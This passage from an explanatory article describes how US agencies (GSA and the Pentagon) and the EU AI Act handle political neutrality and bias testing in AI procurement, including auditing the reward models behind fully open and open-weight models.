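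The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. If a reward model inherits a lean from its base model, the developer didn't put it there on purpose, so the ban on encoding partisan judgements may not apply. The broader demand for neutral tools might still apply, but neither the order nor the guidance sets a standard for measuring neutrality or specifies what a vendor should do when truthfulness and equal treatment conflict, as on the climate question.

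Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, adopted a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency dropped an earlier ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. The requirements now concern the finished model. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the outputs.

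The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October memo calls compliance with the neutrality principles mandatory and supplies template contract language, which officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the General Services Administration's clause distinguishes a "fully open" model, which comes with its training code and datasets as well as its parameters, from an "open-weight" model, which comes with only the parameters. If the datasets include preference data, an auditor could retrain the reward model behind a fully open chatbot, which isn't possible with an open-weight one. But the clause doesn't require anyone to sell the government a fully open model.

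Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires many developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods for regulators, including what the model is designed to optimise for. The Act doesn't single out reward models, though this requirement could plausibly cover them. It doesn't oblige developers to publish a reward model or test it for a political lean.
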